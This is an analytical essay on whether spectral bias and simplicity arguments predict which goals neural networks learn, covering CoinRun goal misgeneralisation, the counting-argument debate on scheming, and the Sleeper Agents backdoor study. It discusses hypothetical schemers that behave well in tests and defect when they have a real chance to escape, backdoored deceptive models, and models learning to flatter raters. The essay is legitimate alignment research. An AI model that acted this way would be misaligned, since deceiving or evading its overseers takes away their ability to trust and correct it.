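The benchmark shows that reward models can make large errors on answers of ordinary length and style. It does not show that a policy would find these errors, because no policy searched for the answers. It also does not show that the errors fall outside the training comparisons, since people may well have preferred answers without caveats in those comparisons.

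### What an audit cannot show

Any audit of a finished reward model may not show where a bias came from, because different causes could produce identical scores. A model that favours confident answers has learned its data correctly if annotators chose those answers for their confidence. If confidence merely correlated with correctness in the comparisons, the bias is a shortcut. If the comparisons contained no information about confidence, the bias comes from the prior.

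Without the training comparisons, an auditor can't tell how rare a test answer was in training, or calculate the kernel's eigenvalues and the overlap matrix, which both depend on the training distribution. Without checkpoints from during training, the auditor also can't tell the order in which the model learned its features. For example, a model may penalise length because developers corrected an earlier preference for it.

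A developer with access to training could distinguish these cases by experiment. To test the preference for confidence, the developer could add pairs of equally correct answers, one hedged and one confident, with each kind winning equally often, then retrain from several random initialisations. If the bias disappeared, the original comparisons had either caused it or failed to rule it out. To separate those two possibilities, the developer could remove every comparison whose answers differ in confidence and retrain again. A bias that survived would have to come from pretraining or from the way the model generalises from other features.

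## Arguments from spectral bias to an AI system's goals

Changing the training data and retraining can also reveal what an agent has learned to pursue. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) did this with CoinRun, a simple platform game. Alignment researchers have since used the result to argue about which goals neural networks tend to learn.

### The coin and the wall

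In the game, an agent starts at the left of a randomly generated level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies competently. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills on new inputs but uses them for something other than the reward.

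An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The standard agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Randomising the coin's position in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placing the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to pursue coins everywhere.

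Kernel theory suggests why so few levels could matter. Suppose a learner scores each screen from two features, the coin C and the end wall W, each equally often +1 and −1, using the kernel CC′ + WW′. If the features always agree in training, the component C − W has an eigenvalue of zero, and the learner can never find out which feature determines the correct score. If they vary independently in 2% of cases, the eigenvalues of C + W and C − W are 1.98 and 0.02, so the learner does learn C − W, but about a hundred times more slowly than C + W.

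Other games gave less encouraging results. In a maze where the cheese had always been in the top right corner during training, agents kept going to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. When the cheese's position in training varied over a region around the corner, agents still relied partly on location unless that region was quite large. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A third earned rewards only for opening chests, but went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned this goal partly because picking up keys happens more often than opening chests. The experiments did not separate the effect of how often a proxy comes up in training from the effect of how simple it is, and they did not measure a kernel.

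Averaged over 950 images, the output of the agent's critic was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, it did so all 114 times it reached the wall and kept moving right, although the critic's output was highest just before the wall. The policy had learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to value the wall.

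A preference for slowly varying functions could explain this mismatch. A policy of moving right produces nearly the same output on every screen, so it is close to a constant function. The critic's output must vary, because the discounted reward rises as the agent approaches the end. The simplest function that fits therefore depends on what the network has to output, and even a perfect prediction of the critic would not have predicted the policy.

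### Reading a preference off the kernel

*Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* hoped to settle such questions by calculation. Its method treats the NTK as a prior over labels. Let K be the table of similarities among a set of inputs, with eigenvectors vᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ. The log probability of a list of labels y is then, up to a constant,

−½ yᵀK⁻¹y = −½ Σᵢ (vᵢ·y)²/λᵢ.

Labels that need components with small eigenvalues are improbable. One can predict a network's output at a new input by keeping the training labels fixed, trying different labels for the new input and choosing the most probable. For the coin agent, one could compare the probabilities of a high and a low value for a screen that shows the end wall without a coin.

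The post applied the method only to a one-dimensional example, where most of the eigenvectors looked like sine waves. It concluded that the theory is not yet much use to alignment researchers, because nobody knows how to express an abstract property such as deceptiveness as a combination of eigenvectors. One reader asked whether the waves came from training on a sine wave. The authors replied that the eigenvectors depend on the inputs, which were evenly spaced, and not on the labels. Images or text would give different eigenvectors, though not necessarily ones that correspond to human concepts.

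In the discussion, one author described predictions that looked wrong even in one dimension. A three-layer network trained on five points had learned a curve with a small bump on either side of zero. At one bump, the prior correctly favoured a higher label, but it kept favouring higher labels up to about 3, where the network had no such spike. At the other bump, the most probable label lay in the opposite direction from the bump.

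With a Gaussian prior, the most probable label at a single new input is the kernel-regression prediction. If the calculation was correct, the network's predictions therefore differed from its kernel's on a problem with five data points. A numerical fault is also plausible, because the formula divides by the eigenvalue λᵢ. If λᵢ is 0.000001, an error of 0.01 in a component that should be zero changes the log probability by 50. The author suspected a misunderstanding of the theory or a mistake in the code.

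Another reader objected that the NTK cannot explain feature learning or transfer between tasks. The author conceded that transfer was a difficulty but questioned whether feature learning needed explaining. Their argument was that a Bayesian learner only multiplies a prior by a likelihood, so a prior that generalised as networks do would be a useful theory even if it did not describe features. The reader replied that neurons in real networks visibly change to detect features such as curves and dogs' noses, that pretraining would hardly help if such features were useless, and that any prior that matched trained networks would have to account for them somehow.

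Both positions are defensible, but the author's doesn't justify using the NTK to predict how a network that learns features will generalise. Under a Gaussian prior, the predictions for the sum of two sets of labels are the sum of the predictions for each. This is generally false of a network that learns features, so a prior that matched one would have to be non-Gaussian. The sample sizes for the quartic reward also support this conclusion, since a network that finds the hidden direction needs far fewer examples than any fixed kernel that treats all directions alike.

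### A parody about overfitting

The best-known use of spectral bias in alignment concerns scheming, which Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) defines as performing well in training to gain power later. He put its probability at about 25% for goal-directed systems that are sophisticated enough to scheme and are trained with baseline methods. He discusses a counting argument that almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to scheme, whereas a model that does well in training without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, in which scheming deserves substantial weight because there are many routes to it, unless something about training rules it out.

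Belrose and Pope (2024) answered the counting argument with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They considered a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible sums of two four-digit numbers. Vastly more functions fit those 992 sums and fail on the rest than fit them and add correctly. The same reasoning therefore implies that the network cannot generalise, but it does.

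Ordinary training finds networks that generalise well even though there are others that fit the training data and generalise badly. Other researchers rewarded failure on held-out data and found networks with near-perfect training accuracy that did no better than chance on the test set. The parameters of these networks were often close to those of networks that generalise well. Belrose and Pope conclude that training does not pick at random among functions that fit the training data, and they put the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less.

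The parody is effective against arguments that count functions, but it is much less informative about goals. A network that adds correctly has passed a test that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. But the coin agent would pass any test drawn from its training levels, and so would a schemer. Belrose and Pope cite evidence that accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on shifted data across many tasks. Belrose added in the discussion that the shift from training to deployment is usually mild and that developers keep retraining on new data. Her critics replied that the shift will be larger once agents have real opportunities to seize power.

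### Program length

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, objected that the parody counted the wrong things. In his own arguments, he measures simplicity by the length of the program needed to describe what a network does. If each bit of a long program is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the program is 2⁹⁰⁰ times as likely to begin with a specific 100-bit sequence as with a specific 1,000-bit sequence. A short rule for addition is therefore far more likely than a long table of memorised answers, so counting programs this way gives the correct prediction that networks generalise.

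A simplicity bias can still favour scheming if enough goals would lead to it. Suppose a single acceptable goal takes 20 bits to specify, and 2,000 goals that would lead to scheming take 30 bits each. Each of these is about a thousand times less likely than the acceptable goal, but together they are almost twice as likely. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Belrose replied that gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a network with a fixed structure rather than searching over programs of different lengths. She argued that an exact theory of the wrong system is worse than no theory, whereas the literature on spectral bias is rigorous and describes actual network architectures. Hubinger answered that informal reasoning about simplicity easily leads to mistakes without mathematics, and that more realistic assumptions mostly do not change his conclusion. He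 agreed that applying any such theory to real networks is precarious. He had already said in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) that researchers do not understand these inductive biases well, so he worked through two scenarios there.

Carlsmith gives a reason to doubt that program length determines which goal a model learns. He grants that simpler algorithms free parameters for other uses, so training may well favour them. But a capable model needs concepts such as honesty and reward to understand the world, whatever its goal is. A simpler goal therefore saves parameters only if pointing to its concept takes fewer of them than pointing to another. With 2⁵⁰ concepts, a label for each takes at most 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, a label uses at most one in 20 billion of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model.

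Under Hubinger's measure, however, a saving of 50 bits makes a goal 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) times as likely. The saving could be negligible or decisive, depending on how strongly training favours each saved parameter, which neither side has measured. Carlsmith also notes an odd implication of a very strong preference for simplicity. If "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the shortest long-term goal, training on gold coins could produce a model with that goal.

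### High-frequency in which inputs?

Belrose and Pope briefly argue that networks are biased against scheming because they are biased towards low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little as their inputs change. A schemer, they say, must change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it is no longer in a test. In the discussion, Belrose added that even randomly initialised networks are biased towards low frequencies, under weak assumptions about their design.

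A function's frequency is defined only relative to a set of inputs and a distribution over them. On the training inputs, a successful schemer behaves exactly as a well-intentioned model would, so the two policies are the same function on those inputs and have equal amounts of every eigenfunction. The order in which a network learns eigenfunctions therefore cannot favour either policy. The argument from spectral bias has to rest instead on the claim that networks extend what they have learned smoothly to inputs unlike the training data.

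The method in *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* can show how much this depends on similarity. Take one test situation and one real opportunity to escape, each with similarity 1 to itself and similarity p to the other. Let +1 stand for cooperating and −1 for defecting. The prior makes cooperating in both situations more probable than cooperating only in the test by a factor of

exp[2p/(1 − p²)].

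With p = 0.9, the factor is about 13,000. With p = 0.1, it is 1.2, and the kernel hardly favours cooperation at all.

Signs that look subtle to a person may not give a high p. If a model's representation clearly separates tests from real use, defecting only in real use can be a slowly varying function of that representation. Capable models also have to respond to small differences in their input, so a bias strong enough to rule out every sharp change in behaviour would also rule out ordinary competence. For example, an assistant should treat "delete the test database" and "delete the live database" very differently, although only one word has changed.

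The argument is more convincing when nothing in training or pretraining has taught the model to separate the two situations. A fixed kernel would then extend good behaviour from one to the other, and a sudden reversal would need some other cause. This gives some reason to doubt that such a model would reverse its behaviour, but much less reason to doubt that a model would do so if it has read about tests, deployment and AI systems that deceive their developers.

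In the Sleeper Agents experiments, Hubinger's team gave language models a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, and trained some of them to write out deceptive reasoning. Safety training removed the behaviour from small models but not from large ones. Hubinger took this as strong evidence that training does not naturally remove deception. A critic replied that the researchers had put the behaviour in directly, so the result shows little about deception that arises as a means to some other goal. Hubinger agreed that the models had not become deceptive on their own.

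The result matters to the frequency argument because it shows that a large network can keep a function that changes sharply in response to a small cue, even through further training. It does not show how likely such a function is to arise without deliberate training, a probability Belrose and Pope consider tiny.

### One measure for goals and behaviour

The two sides use different measures of simplicity, program length and frequency, which can rank functions in opposite orders. Parity has a short program but a high frequency. A sum of the 50 slowest waves, each with an arbitrary ten-digit amplitude, has only low frequencies but takes more than 1,600 bits to write down. Evidence that networks favour low frequencies is therefore not evidence that they favour short programs, and vice versa.

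Even with a single measure of simplicity, a simple reward can require complicated behaviour. Dong and colleagues' task has a simple reward but an extremely complicated best policy, and Harder and Peitz's example has a simple reward but a jagged value function. If spectral bias acts on the policy, it may stop the network from learning to pursue a low-frequency goal well when that goal requires high-frequency behaviour.

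Part of the disagreement is about what a goal is. In Hubinger's analysis, as Carlsmith describes it, a model's complexity is the sum of the complexity of its knowledge, its method of planning and its goal. Only the goal differs between schemers and other models, so how we measure a goal's simplicity matters a great deal. Belrose and Pope doubt that networks have a separate goal of this kind. For them, a goal is a convenient description of many learned habits, so a measure of simplicity should apply to the behaviour.

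The coin agent fits their description better, since its policy and its critic did not share a goal. But it is a small network that maps screens to moves, and a system that plans explicitly might contain something closer to a separate goal. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) suggests that learned algorithms will often behave like collections of partial programs and heuristics, and notes that there is still no mathematical account of how this internal structure relates to generalisation. No one can yet measure frequency or program length in a trained model and use it to calculate a probability of scheming.

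### Why simplicity may help skills more than goals

Some alignment researchers accept that networks favour simple functions but argue that this helps goals less than it helps capabilities. A good general understanding of the world improves a model's performance on almost any training task, so even a badly designed task tends to teach the model something useful. Good intentions don't improve performance so broadly. If raters reward flattery, a model that flatters them scores higher than a sincere one, and a simple rule that includes flattery fits the data better than a simple rule that leaves it out.

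The kernel account supports part of this argument. A bias toward low frequencies can filter out random mistakes in the labels, but not raters' consistent preference for flattery or confidence, which may lie in a leading component that the network learns early. If the intended rule is harder to learn and predicts the ratings less well, more of the same ratings won't make the network switch to it.

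The same researchers argue that errors of skill tend to correct themselves. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that the answers to logarithm problems begin with 2. When it uses such an answer to model a bridge, the result will conflict with other calculations, and a model that wants a working bridge has a reason to look for the mistake. A model that has learned to want people to depend on it gets no comparable sign of error. Whether it tries to change that desire depends on its other desires. It might want to value whatever its developers intended, but only if training gave it that desire.

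This argument doesn't depend on kernels, and it is strongest once developers have stopped supplying feedback. While training continues, they can provide the outside correction that goals otherwise lack. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the levels was enough to greatly improve the agent's goal. But Langosco and colleagues knew they had to separate the coin from the end of the level. A developer who doesn't know which features a model has confused cannot choose training examples that separate them.
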